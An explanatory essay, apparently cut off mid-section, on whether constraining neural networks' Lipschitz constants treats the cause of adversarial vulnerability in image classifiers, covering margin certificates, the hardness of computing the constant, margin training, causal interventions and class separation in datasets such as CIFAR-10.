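# Does bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant treat the cause of adversarial vulnerability?

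## Sensitivity, margins and what a Lipschitz bound guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly can give it a different label after a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to search for the right change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on defences with guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Biggio and colleagues attacked simpler classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers, and named adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014).

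Szegedy and colleagues suggested a partial explanation for adversarial vulnerability. They bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input, and found the bounds very large. The largest possible amplification is called the Lipschitz constant. If a network's constant is small, a small change to the input can't change the output much, which rules out many adversarial examples. Researchers accept this theorem but disagree about whether a small constant treats the cause of the vulnerability. Some think high sensitivity is the root cause, so a small constant removes it. Others think networks are sensitive because of the features they learn from their data, so a small constant treats a symptom.

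### From scores to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. Researchers usually scale these entries to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If "cat" gets 2.1, "dog" gets 1.6 and every other class gets less, the network predicts "cat".

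The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For the cat picture scored above, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means that the network has mislabelled the picture, so an attacker who starts from a correctly labelled picture has to push the margin down to zero.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation radius ε is the largest size the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10, a common choice in ℓ2 is ε = 36/255, about 0.14. At that radius, an attacker could move a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values and move each by about two thirds of a step. Sizes below are in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

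### Global and local Lipschitz constants

Write F(x) for the list of scores. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a function of one variable this is simply its steepest slope. The absolute value |x| has constant 1, and x² has none, because its slope grows without limit. For a network with many inputs and outputs, L is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change, taken over all inputs and all directions of change. The definition applies to the scores and not to the label. A label jumps from one class to another at a boundary, and no function that jumps can have a finite constant, so a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores obey the inequality.

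The global Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, including pixel patterns that resemble no photograph, so one steep region far from all real data is enough to make it large. The local Lipschitz constant applies the same inequality only to inputs within a given distance of a given x, so it never exceeds the global constant and can be much smaller. Either constant can be used for a guarantee at x, as long as the local one covers the whole neighbourhood being guaranteed.

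### The margin certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the link between margin, constant and safe distance that most later work uses. Suppose that x has the correct label and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. By the definition of L, the list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. Pick any rival class. Let a be the amount by which the correct class's score falls, and b the amount by which the rival's score rises. Both are coordinates of the same movement, so

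a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂².

The gap between the two classes shrinks by a + b. When the sum of two squares cannot exceed a fixed value, the sum of the two numbers is largest if they are equal, which here makes each of them L‖δ‖₂/√2. So a + b is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The rival draws level only if a + b uses up the original gap, and the original gap to every rival is at least the margin M(x). It follows that no perturbation with

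‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2 · L)

can change the label. The right-hand side is the certified radius at x. It takes one run of the network to compute, once L is available.

The factor √2 comes from the attacker's best case, in which the change in the network's output is split equally between lowering the winning class's score and raising the runner-up's. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that replaces √2 · L with the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last, multiplied by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. For perturbations measured in ℓ∞, with L also in that norm, the general formula of Brau and colleagues has 2 in place of √2.

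A 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose constant is at most 1, needs a margin above √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20, to certify ε = 36/255. The cat with a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.35, well above 36/255. A picture with a margin of 0.15 has a certified radius of only about 0.11, so the theorem doesn't determine whether an adversarial example exists at 36/255. For a network whose constant is 10, the margin would have to exceed about 2.0.

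The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger and leaves the labels and the certified radius unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number to make a network's stated confidence more accurate. Temperature scaling can correct the confidence, but it cannot add robustness. Similarly, dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but every adversarial example still works, so a low constant helps only if the network also keeps a useful margin.

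Brau and colleagues compare two networks at the same CIFAR-10 image. One is an ordinary ResNet-56, with no limit on its sensitivity and a margin of 10.2. The other is a 1-Lipschitz network with a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. The ResNet's margin is thirty times larger, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a local Lipschitz constant of at least about 100 (10.2 divided by √2 × 0.07). So at ε = 36/255 the ResNet has an adversarial example for this image, while the 1-Lipschitz network provably has none. One image cannot establish the average difference, but it shows why a large margin is not evidence of safety when the Lipschitz constant is unknown.

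### Finding the constant of an ordinary network

Applying the formula to the ResNet requires L, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size. Most networks pass the output of each layer through ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the whole network is a linear map whose stretch is easy to compute. But the number of patterns can double with each added unit, so there are too many to check one by one.

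Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard even with two layers: unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, found that the problem remains hard for about the simplest network one could write down, a plain sum of ReLU units

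f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector formed by summing a subset of a₁, …, aₙ. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ subsets. The function is convex, so finding its lowest point is easy, but deciding whether its steepest slope reaches a given value is NP-complete.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms it is hard to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier. Exact computation is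 also manageable when the input has only a few dimensions, but this does not help with 3,072-dimensional inputs.

In practice researchers use an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which is safe because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. Applying a function with constant L₁ and then one with constant L₂ gives a function with constant at most L₁ × L₂. The constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value and the most that W can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but says it can be far too conservative.

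Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, give a small example of the problem. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 2, because the product allows for both units being on at once, which never happens. In deeper networks such errors multiply. The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched direction, after passing through that layer, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and in trained networks these directions tend not to align. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks on a problem with two input dimensions, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the search found about 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search found about 17, so a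 certified radius based on the product would have been more than a thousand times too small. For the early image classifier AlexNet, their product bound was 36 million.

### Building the bound into the network

The alternative is to design every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the composition rule gives the whole network a constant of at most 1 whatever weights training produces. ReLU already meets this condition. The weight matrices are usually kept orthogonal, which means that WᵀW is the identity matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that such a matrix has constant 1, because the squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv, so W preserves the length of every vector. A matrix that shrinks some directions would also satisfy the bound, but the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer and leaves little difference between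 the final scores.

Ordinary training does not keep weight matrices orthogonal, because each update moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they impose the constraint. One remedy, used in Parseval networks, adds a penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so the strict guarantee is lost. Most current methods instead train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives a matrix of norm at most 1. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ. A third option is to change the optimiser so that each step stays within the set of orthogonal matrices. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, need more elaborate versions of these methods.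 The methods cannot bound standard attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, because these layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant, just as x² has none.

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, so bounding the Lipschitz constant L does not by itself make the radius large. A 1-Lipschitz network that puts the right class only slightly ahead has valid certificates with radii close to zero. The training loss therefore has to reward margin. One common loss equals √2 · L · ε − M(x) when that amount is positive and zero otherwise, so with L = 1 and ε = 36/255 a training image stops contributing once its margin reaches 0.20. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a similar effect by adding √2 · L · ε to the score of every wrong class during training, which pushes the network to put the right class ahead by at least that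 much. They compared this method with layer-wise penalties on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using a 16-layer network and an attack limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Accuracy under the attack was 21% for an ordinarily regularised network, 18% for a Parseval network, 20% for a network with a penalty on its spectral norms and 55% for a network with margin training, which lost about two points of accuracy on unperturbed images. The comparison does not isolate the effect of margins, because the networks also contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal and could undo the Parseval and spectral-norm penalties, whereas the bound in margin training included those layers.

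Margin training also made the product bound much tighter. On a small image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was about 40 times too large after ordinary training and 1.4 times too large after margin training. The looseness depends on the weights, and training against the bound leads to weights for which the bound is fairly tight.

### Certified, robust and correct

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation up to ε. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers bound it from both sides. Certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test inputs that have the correct label and a certified radius of at least ε, is a lower bound. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, because a better attack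 might succeed where this one failed.

The interval can be wide. In the tightness experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the ordinarily trained classifier had a median certified radius of 0.012, while the adversarial perturbations found by their attack had a median size of 0.97. Most of that eighty-fold difference came from the loose product bound, so the tiny certificates are a poor measure of how fragile the network was. Margin training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. A low CRA may mean that a network is easy to fool, or only that the proof method is weak on it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because an input's distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula, but it can still be easy to fool if its margins are small.

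The guarantee also depends on the software computing L correctly. Brau and colleagues note that the power method, the standard way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it is stopped early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. They report an audit by Tobler and colleagues of the reference code for GloRo, a well-known training method. Because the code computed the wrong constant, the auditors could obtain certificates at ε = 1.58 for 98.42% of the test images of handwritten digits, on a model with plentiful adversarial examples within that distance.

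A sound certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network labels a cat "dog" by a wide margin, the formula gives a large radius within which the label stays "dog". Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that the network labels correctly. This check requires the true label, which isn't available for a new picture after deployment. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label. Its certified radius is infinite at every input, but on ten equally common classes its clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy are both 10%, at any ε.

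## What it would mean to treat the cause

"High sensitivity causes adversarial vulnerability" can mean three different things, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The definitional claim is that every adversarial example involves a steep slope. Suppose a perturbation of length ε takes the margin from M down to zero. Between the original picture and the perturbed one, the margin falls by M/ε per unit of distance on average, so somewhere on that line it falls at least that fast. The ResNet-56 that lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07 is an example. The claim is the contrapositive of the margin certificate and needs no experiment. Proofs that an adversarial perturbation exists rely on the same link. According to *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), their key step is to show that the network's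 gradient at the input is large, which implies a large Lipschitz constant.

The origin claim is about what made the slope steep, which could be something in the data, the architecture or the training. If a network relies on a faint texture that a tiny perturbation can reverse, its scores must change over a short distance, so its slope must be steep. In that case the steepness comes from what the network learned. It could also come from the architecture, if many layers each amplify the signal a little and the amplification compounds.

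The remedy claim is that lowering the slope removes the vulnerability while preserving what made the classifier accurate. It can be true even if the origin claim is false. Even if steep slopes came entirely from the data, bounding them could still be the best defence, much as insulin treats diabetes without repairing the pancreas.

### Why a smaller constant is not yet a treatment

Dividing all the scores of a trained network by 1,000 divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but the gaps between the scores shrink by the same factor and every adversarial example still works. Conversely, *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) points out that a certificate remains valid with a large constant as long as the gap between the scores is larger still.

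The position of the boundary between two labels determines vulnerability. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the slope is the length of w, and the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by that length. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number scales the slope but leaves the boundary in place. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) make the same observation about weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, and conclude that small weights are not better in themselves.

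A limit on the slope has an effect if it applies during training, because the usual training loss depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a picture with margin M is log(1 + e^(−M)). At a margin of 0.5, the loss is about 0.47. An unconstrained network can multiply all its scores by ten, which cuts the loss to about 0.007 without moving the boundary. In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant L, the margin can't exceed √2 · L times the distance to the boundary, so beyond a certain point the network can lower the loss on a picture only by moving the boundary further away. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, describe ordinary training as roughly the limit in which the scale of the scores inside the loss grows without bound.

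Galloway and colleagues give a small example. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and attacked it by letting every pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range. Without weight decay, earlier researchers had found a 99% error rate under this attack and 1.6% on clean images. With a strong penalty on the squared size of the weights, the error under attack was 64% and the clean error about 4%. The length of the weight vector can't explain the gain, since length cancels. The penalty changed the vector's direction, which ended up close to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. So a limit on steepness changed which pixels the classifier relied on. (Some of the attacked digits also looked ambiguous to people, so an error rate of zero would be the wrong target.)

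A classifier that gives every image the same label has Lipschitz constant 0 but is useless. Penalizing mistakes does not necessarily rule out poor classifiers. Béthune and colleagues studied a measure that adds the certified radius of each correctly labelled input and subtracts the radius of each mislabelled one. They proved that even when two classes do not overlap, the 1-Lipschitz function that maximizes this measure can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, because large radii on some correctly labelled inputs can outweigh small radii on many mislabelled ones.

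A claim that bounding the Lipschitz constant remedies adversarial vulnerability should specify a perturbation radius and an accuracy. A reasonable version is that, at a stated radius ε, some way of limiting the slope relative to the margin greatly raises robust accuracy and keeps clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary network.

### Cause as what an intervention changes

The usual account of "cause" for questions like this is James Woodward's, from *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that it sets X independently of X's usual causes and affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one, because air pressure drives both. Giving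 patients a pill is not a surgical intervention on the drug, because the act of treatment can help them even if the drug does nothing. Eberhardt quotes Woodward's stricter definition of a direct cause, which also requires holding every other variable under consideration fixed.

It is hard to lower a network's slope without changing which features it uses. A non-robust feature is a pattern in the data that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose a perturbation of length 0.1 turns the pattern for "cat" into the pattern for "dog", and a network relies on this pattern alone. Its margin for "cat" is M before the perturbation and −M after it, a change of 2M. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin can change by at most √2 × 0.1 over that distance, so M is at most about 0.07, but certifying ε = 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20. Imposing that certificate therefore also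 changes how the network uses the feature, which makes it what philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention, one that unavoidably changes several things at once.

It is also unclear whether slope and vulnerability are distinct enough for one to cause the other. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) observes that experiments showing that one thing causes another look very similar to experiments showing that one thing is part of what makes up another. If a researcher halves the slope and holds the margins fixed, the certified radii double because each radius is proportional to the margin divided by the slope. She does need an experiment to learn whether training can produce such a network and how its accuracy changes.

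The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty. When "manipulating" a supposed cause could mean several things with different results, the causal claim is ambiguous until someone says which manipulation they mean. "Lower the Lipschitz constant" is ambiguous in this way. Scaling down the network's scores lowers the constant but leaves the decision boundary unchanged, while constraining every layer during training, with a loss that rewards margin, can change the boundary everywhere.

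### Two interventions

The first test is to train on the same pictures with the Lipschitz constant bounded and a margin requirement matched to ε, then compare clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network. If high sensitivity is the root problem, ordinary networks are more sensitive than the task requires, and accuracy should stay about the same. If sensitivity follows from the features, accuracy should fall, because the bound stops the network from using patterns that helped it label pictures correctly. The two views differ on how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on patterns that a perturbation smaller than ε can reverse.

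A fall in accuracy would not settle the question, because the method of bounding may be at fault. Huster and colleagues, who found the product bound too loose even for |x|, also show that classifiers with strong Lipschitz-based guarantees exist. A supporter of the sensitivity view can therefore blame the layers, the loss or the size of the network. If that explanation is right, the accuracy gap should shrink towards zero as the methods improve. If the gap instead depends on the dataset and stays the same across very different methods, the feature view explains it better.

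The other test is to edit the training pictures so that non-robust features no longer predict the label, then train an ordinary network with no limit on its slope. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) is the best-known source of the idea that networks are vulnerable because they use such features. If that idea is right, the new network should have a lower slope relative to its margin and be harder to fool. If steepness comes from the architecture or the training procedure, the new network should be about as steep as one trained on the original pictures. The comparison has to use the ratio of slope to margin, because training can raise an unconstrained network's raw Lipschitz constant simply by scaling up its scores. The edited pictures may also be easier to tell apart in general, which could lower the slope for reasons unrelated to non-robust features.

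Adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed inputs that an attack generates during training, cannot replace either test. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that adversarial training changes which features a model uses. It also pushes the network to keep its scores stable around each training image, so any gain in robustness is compatible with both views.

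Changing the features and bounding the slope could both reduce vulnerability if the features make the slope steep and the steep slope makes the network easy to fool. The features and the slope would then both be causes in Woodward's sense, with the slope as the more direct one. The two views would still differ on what is lost by bounding the slope, because on the feature view a bound works by removing useful information.

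### A shared cause

High sensitivity and the use of non-robust features might share a cause, perhaps too little training data. With few pictures, training gives a network little evidence about which patterns are reliable and does little to keep its scores steady between examples. More data of the same kind should then make an ordinary network both smoother and less reliant on fragile patterns, without any constraint or editing. A bound on the slope would lower accuracy, but the loss should shrink as the dataset grows.

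The tutorial by Brau and colleagues reports some evidence that training data matters. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set raises certified robust accuracy by about 5%, and adding artificially generated images has raised it by up to 8%. These networks already had bounded slopes, so the bound alone had not made them as robust as they could be. But because the result covers only bounded networks, it doesn't show that an ordinary network becomes less steep when trained on more data.

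Another candidate cause is the size of the network, which has nearly the opposite implication for data. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* describes a conjecture, known as the law of robustness, that a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has far more parameters than training points. If the conjecture is true, adding pictures without enlarging the network could make it steeper, provided it still fits every one of them.

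A third candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 25 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. An attacker with a perturbation of length δ can push each by δ/5, and together they move the target by 25 × 0.2 × δ/5 = δ, as much as pushing the target directly. Random pushes would mostly cancel out. In synthetic settings, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability, and that the perturbations found by a standard attack align with those predicted from the overlaps.

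Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested superposition as a possible cause by intervention. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, and varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped markedly where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack, so the intervention doesn't isolate the effect of superposition, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend they found.

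They then ran the experiment in the other direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. They read this as robustness controlling superposition, but adversarial training adjusts all the weights at once, so it may have changed robustness and superposition without either causing the other. Nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a real network, so in ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could run only this second experiment, using an indirect measure of superposition.

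## The argument that high sensitivity is the root problem

The argument that high sensitivity is the root of adversarial vulnerability has three premises: trained networks amplify small input changes from layer to layer, this amplification makes their scores change much faster with the input than the task requires, and reducing this sensitivity makes a network harder to fool. If all three hold, the vulnerability is a defect in how people build and train networks, and bounding the Lipschitz constant should remove it with little loss of clean accuracy.

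### How layers amplify a small change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied the composition rule to AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. For a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, the bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer corresponds to a far larger matrix, but a Fourier transform splits it into small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of theirs. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000, without counting the normalisation layers.

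No layer in that list stretches a change by more than a factor of 11, so the total is large because the layers' factors multiply. Even the first layer can almost triple a change, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin there. They also pointed out that large upper bounds don't imply that adversarial examples exist.

The adversarial examples they found in AlexNet don't require anything like this slope. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, and over 64 images the average root-mean-square change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel value's range. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5. By the margin certificate, a Lipschitz constant of about 2.8 would be enough for the network to lose a margin of 10 over that distance.

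For large image classifiers, the gap between the product of layer bounds and measured slopes is even wider than in the small networks of Scaman and Virmaux. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an analytical bound of about 2,510 for one pretrained AlexNet, while the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled inputs was 0.0073. For the deeper GoogLeNet, the two figures were 9.67 × 10¹² and 0.048. One reason for the gap, besides the misalignment between layers, is that ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in a group) tend to bring two signals closer together. The true constant lies between the two figures, because a sample can miss the steepest direction. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) obtained tighter bounds than the global ones for AlexNet and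 VGG-16, another large image classifier, by bounding the slope only near a given input, where they could track which units output zero.

A network may not need many layers to be too sensitive. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a single linear score, w·x. An attacker who may change each input value by up to ε raises the score most by increasing the values with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by ε·m·n. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.031, the change is about 0.95, although each input contributes only a tiny amount. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, which explains why random noise rarely produces an adversarial example. If all the weights have the same size, a typical random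 change moves the score by only about 0.017, because the total grows with the square root of n.

On this account, networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Engineers choose units such as ReLU for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues offered the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the slope of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. This one step would be the best possible attack on a linear model. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network mislabel 87% of CIFAR-10 images. (These were preprocessed images, on which ε = 0.1 is smaller than it would be on the usual scale.)

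The attack's success doesn't establish the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear regions of trained networks along the line from an image to its adversarial example. If the linear explanation were right, the two should lie in the same region, or nearly so, but they lay in different regions. The network's slope also changed more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the networks aren't linear over the distance from an image to its adversarial example, though many small input changes can still add up to a large change in the score, as in the calculation of ε·m·n.

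Both early explanations describe a network with a steep slope, but they differ on where it comes from. Szegedy and colleagues attributed it to the compounding of many layers. But they also found adversarial examples for classifiers with only one layer, so compounding can't be the only source. They acknowledged that their spectral analysis doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks either. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged the perturbations made for one of them to a fixed size. These caused a 43% error rate in the other, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. If steep directions were accidents of training, networks trained on different pictures would be unlikely to share them.

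### How steep a classifier has to be

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differed by only a tiny amount, any classifier that labelled both correctly would have to be steep, meaning that its scores would change sharply between them. So whether ordinary networks are steeper than necessary depends on how far apart the classes are.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this in four image datasets by finding the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. They call a dataset r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, so r is half the smallest distance. In the table, ε is the perturbation radius that researchers usually allow in attacks on that dataset.

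| Dataset | Usual ε (ℓ∞) | Smallest distance between classes | r | r ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes. The SVHN figure excludes a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, out of 73,257 images. Restricted ImageNet also has three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four collections (0.220 on CIFAR-10).

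A distance of 0.212 means that, for any two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels, at least one colour value differs by 54 or more of its 255 steps. An attacker limited to ε = 0.031 can change each value by only about 8 steps, which is too few to move one picture even halfway to the other.

Yang and colleagues proved that separation of this kind is enough for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their classifier computes the distance from a picture x to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. The score for class i is

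fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r,

where a lower score is better. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving a picture by a distance d can't change its distance to the nearest dog by more than d. This is the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most d/r, which gives it a slope of at most 1/r.
2. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats, so its cat score is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2. A perturbation of size up to r raises the cat score to at most 1 and lowers the others to at least 1, so no other class overtakes "cat".

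With r = 0.106 on CIFAR-10, the slope is about 9.4 and the classifier is robust up to a distance of 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. Without the division by r, the slope would be 1, the outputs for the right class and any other class would differ by at least 0.212, and the robust radius would be the same.

Yang and colleagues state the theorem for the local Lipschitz constant, but the triangle inequality applies to every pair of inputs, so the same bound holds for the scores everywhere. A small global constant is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy on separated data, at least for functions in general. The ℓ∞ measurements give a weaker guarantee for the ℓ2 attacks that most Lipschitz-bounded networks defend against. The ℓ2 distance between two pictures is at least the ℓ∞ distance, so r is at least 0.106 in ℓ2 as well, but this is below the common radius of 36/255, or 0.14.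 The true ℓ2 separation is probably much larger, since two photographs usually differ in more than one pixel.

Ordinary networks are far less robust than this distance-based classifier. Yang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 93.8% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% at ε = 0.031. Its decision boundary therefore passed within 0.031 of every test image it labelled correctly, whereas the distance-based classifier's boundary is at least 0.106 from every image in the classes.

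Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on these datasets isn't intrinsic. Earlier researchers had argued that it might be, using a constructed distribution in which accurate classifiers must be fragile. Yang and colleagues reply that in this construction the classes overlap and the attacker is allowed to move each input at least as far as the distance between the class averages. Neither condition holds for the image datasets they measured.

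### Existing and being learnable

The main objection to this argument is that a classifier can exist even if no training method can find it. The distance-based classifier requires every possible picture of a cat, but a training set contains only 5,000. Suppose that a new picture of a cat is 0.5 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest dog. A classifier that measures distances to the training pictures would label it "dog". This is compatible with the measured separation of 0.212, which is a minimum distance between pictures of different classes and doesn't limit how far a new cat can be from the training cats.

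The theorem would apply even if the labels were meaningless. If someone shuffled the labels of all the CIFAR-10 pictures, two pictures with different labels would still be at least as far apart as the closest two pictures in the collection. As long as there were no near-duplicates, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would therefore exist for the shuffled labels. But nobody could learn to predict the labels of new pictures, because the labels would follow no pattern.

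The premise that networks are steeper than they need to be is well supported for labelling a known set of pictures, but much less so for learning from a sample to label new ones. Although a smoother classifier exists, 50,000 training pictures might not contain enough information to find it, so some steepness might be unavoidable even with the best possible training.

Yang and colleagues recognise much of this. The theorem concerns all the pictures a class could contain, but they measured only samples. They expect very close pairs from different classes to be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. They also built neural networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such functions. They leave open how to train such networks. In an earlier version, *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (Yang, Rashtchian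 and colleagues, 2020), they wrote that the function "may be quite challenging to find". They also cite a constructed problem in which finding a robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

Goodfellow and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2014. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate essentially any function, including one that is constant near each training picture, but training is not guaranteed to find such a function. Ordinary training doesn't require it, since the loss depends only on the scores at the training pictures.

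### Lower slope, lower vulnerability

Some of the earliest evidence that a lower slope helps comes from the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay and measured the average perturbation needed to make each one mislabel every training image. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 increased this perturbation from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but it also increased the error on clean test images from 7.4% to 20%.

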